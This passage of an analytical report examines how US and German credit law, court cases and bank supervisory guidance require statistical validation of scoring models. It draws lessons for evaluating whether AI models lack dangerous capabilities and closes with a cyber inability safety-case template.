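The official comments on Regulation B gave the example of a lender that requires a minimum income for an overdraft. The rule might exclude more women and minority applicants, but it would probably be lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. A comment added in 1995 warned that neutral factors in a statistically sound scoring system could also be challenged under the effects test. Good validation therefore helped a lender at the second stage of the test, but the lender still had to pass the third. If dropping the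 ZIP ratings in the example above would have added one defaulter and led the lender to approve many more black applicants, the lender could have lost.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended this arrangement with a final rule that it published on April 22, 2026, and that took effect on July 21. The amended Regulation B states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) reports. The Bureau received roughly 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

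In its proposal, the Bureau argued mainly that ECOA lacks the "effects-based language" found in other statutes (quoted in National Association of Consumer Advocates, *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule*, 2025). The Supreme Court allowed effects claims over age discrimination at work in 2005 and over housing in 2015, relying partly on phrases about practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker or "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA forbids discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" race, age and the other protected traits, but it has no such phrase.

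The consumer advocates reply that "on the basis of" permits effects claims. History also supports them. The committees that reported on the 1976 amendments assumed that courts would use the effects test, as Evans noted in *Cherry*, and regulators accepted it for almost half a century. Procaccini observed in 2013 that no court had adopted the lenders' contrary reading. This supports the advocates less than it might seem to, because some appeals courts only assumed that effects claims were available. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., expressly left the question open in *Garcia v. Johanns* (2006).

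The challengers have the stronger argument from history, but the Bureau has the stronger argument from the text, which probably counts for more with the present Supreme Court. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency that administers them. They may still give weight to an interpretation that the agency adopted early and held consistently, which favours the challengers.

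Two fair-lending nonprofits and two consultancies sued the Bureau in Washington on May 27. They argue that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the Bureau did not follow the required procedures. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they also argue that a defect in the acting director's appointment independently invalidates the rule.

Judge Beryl Howell has not yet decided the challenge to the rule. The plaintiffs did not ask her to suspend the rule while the case is pending, and the parties have until January 12, 2027 to finish their written arguments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The blog predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the dispute will eventually reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit in Boston's federal district court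 on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, National Consumer Law Center). Appeals in the two cases would go to different courts, which could disagree.

The 2026 rule did not change the definition of a statistically sound system, but it removed a main way for applicants to make lenders defend their statistics in court. If the plaintiffs win, the ruling might do little for people whom lenders refuse in the meantime, because ECOA's good-faith defence still applies if a court later strikes the rule down.

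### The validation study in Albemarle

Judges have examined the statistics in employment cases. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), which concerned a North Carolina paper mill that had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. Applicants for those jobs had to score at least 100 on the Beta Examination, a test of nonverbal intelligence, and 18 on the Wonderlic, a test of verbal ability. Few black workers who tried to transfer into the skilled jobs passed.

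The company had taken the Wonderlic pass mark from a national norm without checking whether it suited the mill. Four months before trial, it hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the plant and designed a "concurrent" study, which compares existing employees' test scores with their current job performance. Plant officials carried it out without his supervision.

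The study covered 105 employees, all but four of them white, in ten groups of jobs. Without knowing the test scores, two supervisors compared each employee with every co-worker in the group and judged who did the better job. The psychologist then calculated a phi coefficient for each group, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect one. He used the conventional 5 percent significance level.

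The trial court accepted the study as proof that the tests were related to the jobs. The Supreme Court disagreed and identified four defects.

The Beta scores correlated significantly with the supervisors' rankings in only three job groups. At least one form of the Wonderlic did so in seven, but the two forms, which were supposed to be interchangeable, often gave different results. The mill required both the Beta and the Wonderlic, and that combination correlated significantly with the rankings in only two groups. An employer could extend a test to jobs it had not studied if those jobs did not differ significantly from the studied ones, but nobody had analysed what skills any of the jobs needed. The Court thought the uneven results suggested that the jobs did differ.

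That last inference is doubtful. With n people in a group, a phi coefficient must exceed roughly 1.96/√n to be significant at the 5 percent level. The groups averaged about ten people, so the threshold was about 0.6, which is very high for an employment test. If the true correlation had been 0.4 in every group, only about one group in five would have reached significance. The patchwork of results could have come from small samples even if the tests worked equally well in every group.

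Albemarle still deserved to lose on this point, because it had to prove that the tests worked and its study was too small to do so. But a small study helps an AI developer who argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a small test is likely to miss one. A court that required only the absence of a significant result would reward the developer for testing less.

**Vague ratings.** The supervisors had to decide which employees "did a better job", regardless of the work each one was doing. The Court found this standard "fatally open to divergent interpretations". One supervisor might have valued speed and another care, and the study could not have detected the difference. Lenders mostly avoid this problem because they can define a default precisely, but AI evaluators often can't avoid it. If experts grade how "useful" a model's answers would be to an attacker, the grades mean little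 unless the experts share a definition of useful help.

Most of the employees in the study worked near the top of their departments, but the mill used the tests to select people for jobs lower down. The Court would have allowed this if most new workers could expect to rise to the higher jobs within a reasonable time, without the jobs changing much. The trial court had made no findings about that. The study also did not support the pass marks, because a correlation between test scores and job performance does not show that people below a particular score cannot do the work. Some white employees in high-ranking jobs had scored as low as 8 on the Wonderlic, ten points below what the mill required of applicants.

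**An unrepresentative sample.** The mill's validation study examined experienced workers, nearly all of them white. The applicants who had to take the tests were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. The Court relied on the American Psychological Association's standards, which called for validating a test on people in the same situation as those who would take it. Because of past discrimination, the mill had few black employees in senior jobs to study. Federal guidelines excused this gap only provisionally, until the employer could include such employees in a study. Regulation B makes a similar allowance for lenders that use scorecards obtained from others.

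The Court also considered who had done the work, and said in a footnote that studies closely controlled by an interested party in litigation "must be examined with great care". The company claimed to have validated its older tests when it introduced them, but it had kept no record, and the Court refused to rely on officials' vague memories. Both points apply to AI developers, which usually run many of the tests of their own models and decide how much of the results to publish.

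In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court without outlawing employment tests, and left open the possibility that the mill could use its tests provisionally while it tried again to validate them. Two justices objected to how heavily the majority relied on the federal guidelines. Justice Blackmun warned that if courts applied them too rigidly, employers would face impossibly expensive studies and might turn to hiring quotas instead.

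The next year, in *Washington v. Davis*, the Court was more lenient. It accepted a verbal test for police recruits because scores were related to performance in the training course, without requiring proof that they predicted performance on patrol. The two decisions leave it unclear how closely a proxy must match the outcome that matters. An evaluator who tests a model on practice exercises instead of real attacks faces the same question.

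### Germany's rule and the SCHUFA case

German law made statistical soundness a condition of using almost any credit score, whether or not the score included age. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect in 2018, covered scores that businesses used to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with a person. A business could use such a score only if a "scientifically recognised mathematical-statistical procedure" showed that the data behind it were relevant to the predicted behaviour.

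This wording, like Regulation B's "accepted statistical principles and methodology," leaves the details to the profession. But section 31 applied the test to the data in the score as well as to the score as a whole, which brought it closer to the question Evans would have put to Amoco. A score that failed section 31's test was unlawful, whereas Regulation B only reclassifies a failing score as judgmental. But section 31 did not expressly require periodic revalidation.

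It also barred businesses from calculating a score from address data alone and required them to tell the person before using an address at all. Amoco's system would have met the first condition because it had 37 other factors, but the company would still have had to notify Cherry and show that her ZIP code was relevant.

The EU Court of Justice considered section 31 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied it with information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in general terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions.

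The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. EU data protection law forbids fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. The Court reasoned that, if SCHUFA's view were right, the applicant would have had nobody to question, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

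Section 31 might have provided the legal authorisation, but the Court noted serious doubts about whether it was compatible with EU law and left that question to the German court. The Court did not examine whether SCHUFA's statistics were sound. In 2024 the German government proposed replacing section 31 with a section 37a, which would have kept the requirement of a scientifically recognised procedure and banned the use of addresses, names and social media data in scores. The bill lapsed when early elections ended the parliamentary term.

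The EU Court has since made it easier for individuals to question a score. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business (C-203/22), it ruled that a person may demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. An American applicant usually has to sue the lender to get comparable information.

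## The American Express order of 2012

In October 2012, two federal agencies announced an order against American Express Centurion Bank, a card-issuing subsidiary of American Express in Salt Lake City. One was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and the other was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. One of the order's many terms was that the bank's scoring models had to meet the statistically sound standard wherever Regulation B required it.

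The finding behind that term takes up one sentence of the FDIC and CFPB's 35-page *Joint Consent Order* (2012). The agencies found that between February and October 2010 the bank used a "partially implemented age-split score card" that worked as "an improper second look" for applicants aged 35 and under. According to the CFPB, the FDIC and Utah's state bank regulator had discovered the bank's violations in a routine examination. The CFPB took over part of the investigation when the bureau opened in 2011.

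### Why lenders split scorecards by age

An ordinary scorecard gives every applicant the same points for the same answer. An age-split system uses separate scorecards for different age groups, because the same fact can mean different things at different ages. BankersOnline's *The Regulation B Commentary Is Proposed* (1996) gives the example of recent job changes, which may be a good sign in a young applicant and a bad one in an applicant over 40.

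Suppose a lender studies 2,000 borrowers aged 35 or under and 2,000 older ones, and half of each group changed jobs recently. Among the younger borrowers, 5 percent of the job changers defaulted and 7 percent of the others did. Among the older borrowers, 7 percent of the job changers defaulted and 5 percent of the others did. Across all 4,000 people, job changers and non-changers both defaulted at 6 percent, so a single scorecard that ignored age would give job changes no points. Separate scorecards for the two age groups could use the information, but the lender would need more data because each scorecard needs enough defaults of its own.

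Splitting scorecards by age raised a legal problem because a lender may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A 70-year-old might fail on the scorecard for her own age group but pass on the one for people in their forties. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1995), a proposed change to the official comments on Regulation B, would have required the lender to rescore her on every other scorecard in the system and approve her if she passed on any of them.

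The Federal Reserve received about 70 responses to the whole proposal, mostly from financial institutions and their lawyers. Some pointed out that the regulation protects elderly applicants as a class and does not promise each of them the best available scorecard. Others complained about the cost. The most interesting objection was that a scorecard built without data on elderly borrowers is not a sound way to score them, so rescoring them on it would invalidate a system that was otherwise statistically sound. After these objections, the Federal Reserve modified the proposal in its final comments of September 1996.

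Under the version the Federal Reserve adopted, a lender may use a separate scorecard for young applicants if the scorecard that covers the elderly also covers most of the people being scored, as Compliance Action's *Reg B* (1996) explained to bankers. The Federal Reserve later made only technical changes to these comments in its general revision of Regulation B, proposed in *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1999) and completed in a final rule of the same name (2003).

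The current text, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, treats a system with a wide upper card as one that does not score age, so the ban on assigning a negative value to elderly applicants' age does not apply. If the lender puts elderly applicants in a narrower band, the system does score age, and the lender must make sure the system doesn't disadvantage them as a class.

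A split at 35 seems to fit the permitted pattern if one scorecard covers everyone aged 36 and over. It is less clear whether such a system must also be statistically sound. The comment settles the question about the elderly, but the lender still uses each applicant's age to choose a scorecard, and Regulation B generally forbids taking age into account outside a statistically sound system. The CFPB evidently thought the system's quality mattered, since its factsheet on the case, *Ending Illegal Credit Card Practices*, says ECOA requires systems that take age into account to be "properly designed and implemented".

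### How the second look worked

The agencies did not publicly describe how the bank's scorecards fitted together. Their finding most likely means that the bank scored everyone on a general scorecard, introduced the new scorecard first for younger applicants, and used it to reconsider those who had failed. The bank did not reconsider applicants over 35 in this way.

Maya, 30, and Robert, 50, are invented applicants who both apply in June 2010. Each scores 610 on the general scorecard, below the cut-off of 640. The bank rescores Maya on the scorecard for younger people, which takes off fewer points for a short credit history. She gets 655 and receives a credit card. The bank does not rescore Robert, so it turns him down. After the bank completes the system in October, the same application from Robert would score 650 and succeed.

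The completed system would score Maya and Robert once each, using the scorecard for their own age group. During the rollout, Maya had two chances and Robert had one.

The law compares applicants with each other, and in June the bank treated two people with the same score differently because of their ages. The bank could have argued that nobody lost anything, since the new card only added approvals and Robert would have failed on the general card in January 2010 too, but that would not have changed the comparison. Regulation B lets lenders favour the elderly, so the bank could lawfully have offered a second look to applicants aged 62 or over. The regulation has no similar allowance for people of 30, outside special-purpose credit programmes.

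A second look also changes a system's error rates. The scorecard in the earlier example passed 800 of 1,000 repayers and 30 of 100 defaulters. Suppose a general card and a young applicants' card each get those results for applicants aged 35 and under, but don't pass all the same people. Of these applicants, 740 repayers and 18 defaulters pass both cards. The last column shows the results for a lender that accepts anyone who passes either card.

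| Applicants aged 35 and under | General card only | Young applicants' card only | General card, then young applicants' card |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repayers accepted, of 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 860 |
| Defaulters accepted, of 100 | 30 | 30 | 42 |
| Default rate among those accepted | 3.6% | 3.6% | 4.7% |

The combination accepts more good borrowers and more bad ones than either card alone. A lender might be happy with that trade, but it would have to validate the two-step procedure to learn about it, because separate validations of the two cards would not reveal it. The example also shows the size of the unfairness. If the general card works equally well for older people, a 50-year-old who would repay has a 20 percent chance of refusal, compared with 14 percent for a 30-year-old who would repay.

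Introducing a new system in stages is a common precaution in software, because a fault then affects fewer people. The bank may have had no worse motive than that. It could have limited the risk more fairly by randomly choosing some applicants of every age and scoring each on the card for their age, though both cards would have had to be ready.

### What the bank had to do

The order gave the bank 30 days to bring every model it used on card applicants into line with ECOA and Regulation B. Models had to meet the statistically sound standard where Regulation B required it. In the same 30 days, the bank had to adopt written procedures for checking compliance, with particular attention to model validation. The procedures had to cover record-keeping, including "specific documentation of all validation, analysis, and testing", and prohibit the staged introduction of any age-split model.

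That ban is broad enough to cover even a random trial. The agencies said Regulation B already imposed it, but neither the rule on evaluating applications nor the comments on that rule mention staged introduction. The agencies probably inferred it from the general ban on age discrimination. That inference is reasonable for a rollout like the bank's but weaker for one that treats all ages alike.

The remedy covered applicants over 35 whom the bank had refused under the partial system but would have approved under the system it completed in October 2010. Robert qualifies, but a 50-year-old who would have scored 620 on the new scorecard does not, although he too had one chance where younger people had two. To identify who qualified, the bank had to work out how the completed system would have treated each old application.

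The bank had to certify that it had invited all of these people to reapply, reconsidered everyone who responded, and offered credit to those who now qualified. It also had to report how many it had refused again, and why. It had to remove from their credit files the inquiries it had made when they first applied, since lenders can read a recent inquiry as a sign of risk. Under the order, the bank could still refuse someone whose finances had worsened since 2010, even if she would have received a card had it treated her properly the first time.

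Such a remedy depends on old records. Regulation B normally requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months. For a person refused in February 2010, that period ended in March 2012, six months before the bank signed the settlement. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep its records longer, but if examiners had arrived two years later, the bank might already have lawfully discarded the records showing which applicants it had wronged.

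The order required annual independent audits of compliance, an accounting firm to verify the refunds, and outside consultants for the compliance programme, staffing and management. It did not require an independent statistician to validate the scoring models. The bank itself certified what it had done for the older applicants.

### The refunds and fines

News of the case centred on an estimated $85 million in refunds to about 250,000 customers of three American Express companies. The money went to customers whom the companies had misled about old debts or debt forgiveness, those promised a $300 bonus with the "Blue Sky" card, and those who had paid unlawful late fees. None of it was for age discrimination. The agencies also found that the companies had failed to tell credit bureaus when customers disputed information, but that violation led to no refunds.

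The order attributed every violation found in the bank's examination, except the one involving age, to poor oversight of the affiliates and contractors that ran most of its consumer business. The agencies did not publish the cause of the age violation or how many older applicants the bank had wrongly refused.

Regulators fined the American Express companies $27.5 million in total. Centurion's share under the joint order was $7.8 million for all its violations, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of that was for the age finding. The headline of the FDIC's press release mentioned only debt collection and card marketing.

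### A sound design and an unsound system

The agencies used the October 2010 system to decide who had been wrongly refused, which suggests that they had no serious objection to its design. However, they never certified it as statistically sound, and their descriptions of what went wrong differ. The factsheet attributes the problem to incomplete implementation. In *Remarks by Kent Markus in an American Express Enforcement Action*, the CFPB official told reporters that the bank "did not appropriately design and implement" the system for applicants over 35. He may have been speaking imprecisely, or the agencies may have known of a design fault that they did not publish.

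A validation report supports the use of a system only if that system is the one that was validated. Even if the bank's statisticians had built and validated both cards perfectly, their work would have described a system that scored each applicant once, on the card for the right age group, and the bank was running a different system from February to October.

The case is weak legal authority. In the FDIC and CFPB's *Stipulation and Consent to the Issuance of a Joint Consent Order* (2012), the bank accepted the order "without admitting or denying" the findings and gave up its rights to a hearing and court review. No judge considered whether the partial system failed the standard or whether Regulation B forbids staged introductions. Neither side published any validation statistics, so the case doesn't show how well a scorecard must separate good borrowers from bad.

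AI developers can easily repeat the bank's mistake. A developer might test a model that cannot run code or search the web, find that it fails at cyberattacks, and then sell it with both abilities enabled. Even if the test was excellent, it measured a different system from the one sold. Better tools can greatly change a model's results, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo. A developer that gives some customers extra tools or weaker safeguards therefore also needs evidence about that version, however few people use it.

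The order's ban on staged introductions would make a poor rule for AI. The bank's staging was harmful because it sorted people by age. A developer that releases a model first to a few vetted users limits the damage if its tests missed something, as long as it has tested the version those users get.

The rule on records would transfer better. The bank could identify the people it had wronged because it could compare the old decisions with those of the finished system. A developer that later discovers a better way to bring out a model's abilities can recheck its earlier conclusion only if it has kept the exact model, tools and settings it tested, along with those it released.

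## Bank examiners' guidance on scoring models, 1997 to 2026

Regulation B requires validation only from lenders that score applicants on age, but bank examiners came to expect validation of scoring systems in general. Braunstein explained this expectation to Congress in 2010 by saying that a system that meets the standard is more likely to predict risk and less likely to raise fair-lending problems.

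Federal Reserve examiners reviewed scorecards in two kinds of examination. In a fair-lending examination, they checked every factor in a bank's own system for stand-ins for race or other forbidden traits. If a factor raised doubts, they could ask how much it added to the predictions and whether another factor could replace it. Amoco never had to answer those questions about its ZIP codes in court. In a safety and soundness examination, which concerns the risks a bank takes with its own money, they checked that the score was based on historical data, measured the risk of default and gave consistent results over time.

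### The 1997 bulletin

In May 1997, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Credit Scoring Models* (Bulletin 1997-24). In it, the OCC told banks to demonstrate that their statistically developed models were "valid as defined in Regulation B". This applied to both purchased models and those a bank had built, and the OCC made no exception for models that did not use age.

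Credit law made that exception, as BankersOnline's *Validating a Credit Scoring System* (2001) explained to one banker, but examiners would have objected if a national bank had relied on it.

The OCC issued the bulletin because its examiners had found banks misusing scorecards. Some banks had staff who could not monitor a model's performance, or computer systems that could not track it. Others used models on products or in regions the models were not developed for. The OCC allowed a bank entering a new market to borrow an existing model as a second-best approach, provided the bank first checked that the new customers were likely to resemble the old ones. The bank then had to do a fuller analysis soon afterwards, for example within three months. Regulation B sets no such deadline for a borrowed system.

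Most of the bulletin's technical appendix dealt with models already in use. Banks had to report changes in the mix of applicants ("front-end" reports) and how the loans turned out ("back-end" reports), although a borrower's creditworthiness may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months. Many banks did not keep a dated log of changes in lending policy and similar events. The OCC recommended one so that a bank whose losses rose could tell whether its model or its strategy was responsible.

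In the appendix's example, people who scored 200 in the development sample produced 60 good accounts for every bad one, but people with that score later produce only 30. If the odds have halved at every score, the model still ranks applicants correctly, and its developer will probably call it valid. But the share of bad accounts at a score of 200 has roughly doubled, from 1.6 to 3.2 percent, and a bank that keeps its old cut-off will lose more than it planned.

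A capability test could fail in the same way. Suppose it ranks ten AI models correctly, and better tools then make all ten more capable. The ranking still holds, but a score that once indicated a harmless model may no longer do so.

### Overrides

An override is a decision that departs from the score, so a bank that constantly overrides its scorecard is no longer making decisions with the system it validated. The OCC distinguished among overrides that follow a bank's policy, those based on information the model lacks (such as a large deposit), and those based on "gut feeling". It wanted banks to count each type and measure how the resulting loans performed.

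The OCC recommended two rates. The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank refuses, and the low-side rate is the share below it whom the bank approves. Some banks made their low-side rate look better by replacing the single cut-off with a band of scores, sending everyone in the band to a loan officer, and leaving those cases out of the count.

Suppose a bank has a score band from 190 to 210, with 1,000 applicants inside the band and 4,000 below it. The bank approves 500 of those in the band and 100 of those below it. It counts only applicants below the band, so its low-side override rate is 100 out of 4,000, or 2.5 percent. The OCC told banks to count everyone below the top of the band, which makes the rate 600 out of 5,000, or 12 percent.

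Loan records can show whether low-side overrides were wise, because the borrowers either repay or default, but they show much less about high-side overrides, because the bank never made those loans. Examiners also checked overrides for discrimination. If loan officers approved white applicants who scored 185 and refused black applicants who scored about the same, the examiner would ask whether the refused applicants were as well qualified as the approved ones.

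AI developers also override their tests, for example when a model exceeds a preset warning score on a biology test but the company's experts conclude that it is still below the danger threshold. The experts may be right, since the test may be crude. But a developer that followed the OCC's approach would record the reason for each override, count the overrides in each direction and check the experts' judgment when better evidence arrived. If every override favoured release, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the experts.

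### The 2011 guidance on model risk

In 2001, after the bulletin, an OCC official said that examiners were finding more and more fundamentally flawed scoring models in fair-lending examinations, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OCC Finds Growing Trend in Flawed Credit Score Models* (2001). By then the OCC had also published guidance on validating models of all kinds. The closing slides of its 2006 workshop, *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models*, describe validation as a process that is part of sound bank management and "Not a 'pass-fail' test".

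In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC extended this approach beyond validation in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7 after the Federal Reserve's letter number. The guidance covered almost any method that turns data into quantitative estimates, whether a bank used it to approve loans or to value securities. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The Federal Reserve and the OCC cited earlier banking guidance and capital rules as its forerunners, so its resemblance to Regulation B probably comes more from shared statistical practice than from direct copying.

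The guidance divided validation into three parts. The first, an evaluation of conceptual soundness, begins before a bank uses the model. Reviewers examine why the developers chose their data, variables and assumptions, and whether the data represent the bank's customers. They also change the inputs slightly to see how much the predictions change. If one extra month in a job moved an applicant's predicted chance of default from 3 to 9 percent, they would suspect the model was unstable.

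**Ongoing monitoring** starts when the model goes into use. The bank checks that the model's software and data feeds work properly, and compares its results with another model's. Agreement is reassuring, but both models may share a fault. The bank also tracks overrides, which are cases where loan officers depart from the model. If the officers consistently do better in these cases, the bank probably needs to rebuild the model.

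The third part, **outcomes analysis**, compares predictions with what happened. One form is back-testing, which uses data from a period not used to build the model. Suppose a scorecard predicts that 4 percent of 500 new loans, or 20 loans, will default. Chance alone would usually produce between about 11 and 29 defaults. If 35 borrowers default, the bank should look for a cause. That range assumes that defaults are independent, but a recession can push many borrowers into default together.

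The agencies insisted that a holdout sample could not replace back-testing. A holdout usually comes from the same years as the rest of the development data, so it cannot show whether the formula still works after the economy changes. AI evaluators lack outcome data on catastrophes, so they cannot back-test predictions of them.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank could start using a model that it lacked the data to validate properly, but it had to document that fact, tell senior management and compensate with other controls, such as a limit on how much it lent based on the model's output. This part of the guidance transfers best to dangerous-capability evaluations. A developer without outcome data could still rely on a test, but it would have to state what it had been unable to validate and add safeguards to compensate.

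### Independent challenge

The 2011 guidance also required "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's faults and get them corrected. Regulation B's definition has no such requirement. Validators generally had to be people who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it was judged valid. Developers could do some of the validation work, but an independent party had to review that work critically and carry out further checks.

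The agencies had noticed that people who use a model seldom question results that benefit them. A loan manager whose bonus depends on lending volume will complain if a scorecard refuses too many applicants, but is unlikely to complain if it accepts too many. A company waiting to release an AI model has a similar reason to accept a reassuring test result.

Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and a reviewer can have some of these without the others. An internal safety team may understand a model thoroughly but lack the authority to delay its release, while an outside evaluator may have no financial interest in the release but too little time with the model to find its faults. The guidance allowed a bank's own employees to do the review if they had enough separation from the developers and enough standing to have a model changed or withdrawn.

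### The revision of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is shorter and less demanding, but it keeps effective challenge and all three parts of validation. It also applies the same principles to models that banks buy from vendors, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret.

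| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Overrides | Banks should evaluate the reasons and track the results | No mention |
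| Example of a reason to use a model before validation | Too little data | Urgent business need |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Outside the scope |

The OCC issued the same guidance through *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, which also rescinded Bulletin 1997-24 and its appendix. This removed the instruction that scoring models be valid as Regulation B defines the term, as well as the recommended override rates. A regression-based scorecard still counts as a model under the new guidance because its points come from statistical theory, even though adding them up is simple arithmetic.

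The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This is a smaller change than it sounds, because rules the agencies adopted in 2021, cited in a footnote, already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. Examiners can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, but they must show that violation or practice, not just a missed annual review.

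Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies explain that both are "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI.

Oddly, the exclusion can leave banks with less guidance on methods that are harder to check. Suppose a bank asks a language model to read applicants' bank statements and estimate each person's chance of default. The 2011 guidance covered this because the output is a quantitative estimate, but the 2026 guidance does not. The 2026 guidance would apply if the bank instead used a logistic regression on the same statements.

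### What has followed for AI

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. Their announcement included no specific questions. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that regulators were already questioning banks privately about AI, but still described the formal request as a plan. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

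In September, the umbrella organisation for state supervisors, who oversee about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

On November 4 the OCC filled part of the gap for national banks by issuing *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" as a new name for artificial intelligence. The OCC says the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers the rest. The framework's sixteen components include testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge.

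The OCC's framework sorts uses of AI by what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people supervise it. A simple program that can move money may rank as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. That would suit dangerous-capability evaluations, where one success in a thousand attempts may matter more than the average score. But the law firm points out that the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and it describes the older model risk principles only as possibly "instructive" for these systems.

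### Proportionate supervision or a lost standard

The 2026 changes can be defended as proportionate. The lender described earlier, with 2,000 finished loans and 60 defaulters, would learn little from an annual validation, because one more year might add only 20 or 30 defaults. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. Large banks still have the main principles and their own financial reasons to follow them. Rules written for numerical estimates do not easily fit generative AI that writes emails or negotiates with customers. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can apply their existing tools to AI without new rules.

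Critics see the guidance as a retreat. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers have to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal exclusion.

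For ordinary credit scoring, the critics are right about the details but not the principles. Competent validators will still compare scores with defaults, but examiners have lost the written detail that let them tell a reluctant bank exactly what to count, such as every approval inside a cut-off band. The agencies could have kept the 1997 appendix as an optional technical guide at no cost to small banks.

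The critics' case is stronger for generative AI used in lending. The agencies could have excluded chatbots and drafting tools but kept any system that estimates a borrower's risk, because the bank can eventually check those estimates against whether borrowers repaid. The novelty of such a system is a reason to validate it more often. The OCC's framework reduces the problem, but it applies only to the OCC's own examiners and lets them decide how much validation to expect.

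A size threshold would also work poorly in AI law. Lighter supervision is reasonable for small banks because their potential losses are limited, but a small developer's model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Potential harm is therefore a better guide than size to how much evidence a developer needs.

Rescinding guidance does not change a regulation, so Regulation B's definition still binds lenders. A bank that uses a language model to score applicants' age must meet all four of the definition's requirements, including periodic revalidation, even though the April guidance does not cover that model.

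## Statistical evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Without outcome data, an AI developer making an inability argument has only a series of tests that the model failed, and it must persuade others that the model would also fail at the real task. A statistician can calculate how strongly these failures support that conclusion, but only if the tests are independent and resemble what an attacker would attempt.

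### From a test score to a claim of safety

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a cyber inability template that shows how many steps separate a test score from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template starts from that claim and divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. A developer can list conventional attacks and test for them, but it cannot do this for attacks nobody has thought of, so it has to watch for those after release and be ready to take the model offline. That plan fails if the developer has published the model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

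For conventional attacks, the developer describes the harm as a set of threat scenarios, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model is too capable if it makes that person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. Developers have to test at least the easiest scenarios, on the assumption that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This assumption is weak because a model may be worse than a novice at one routine step and better than an expert at another.

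The developer then chooses proxy tasks. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The danger threshold depends on how people perform on them. If non-experts with only a search engine capture 10 percent of the flags and apprentices capture 35 percent, a model that captures 20 percent is below the apprentice level. Finally, the developer must show that its evaluators made no serious mistakes and drew as much ability out of the model as the attacker in the scenario could.

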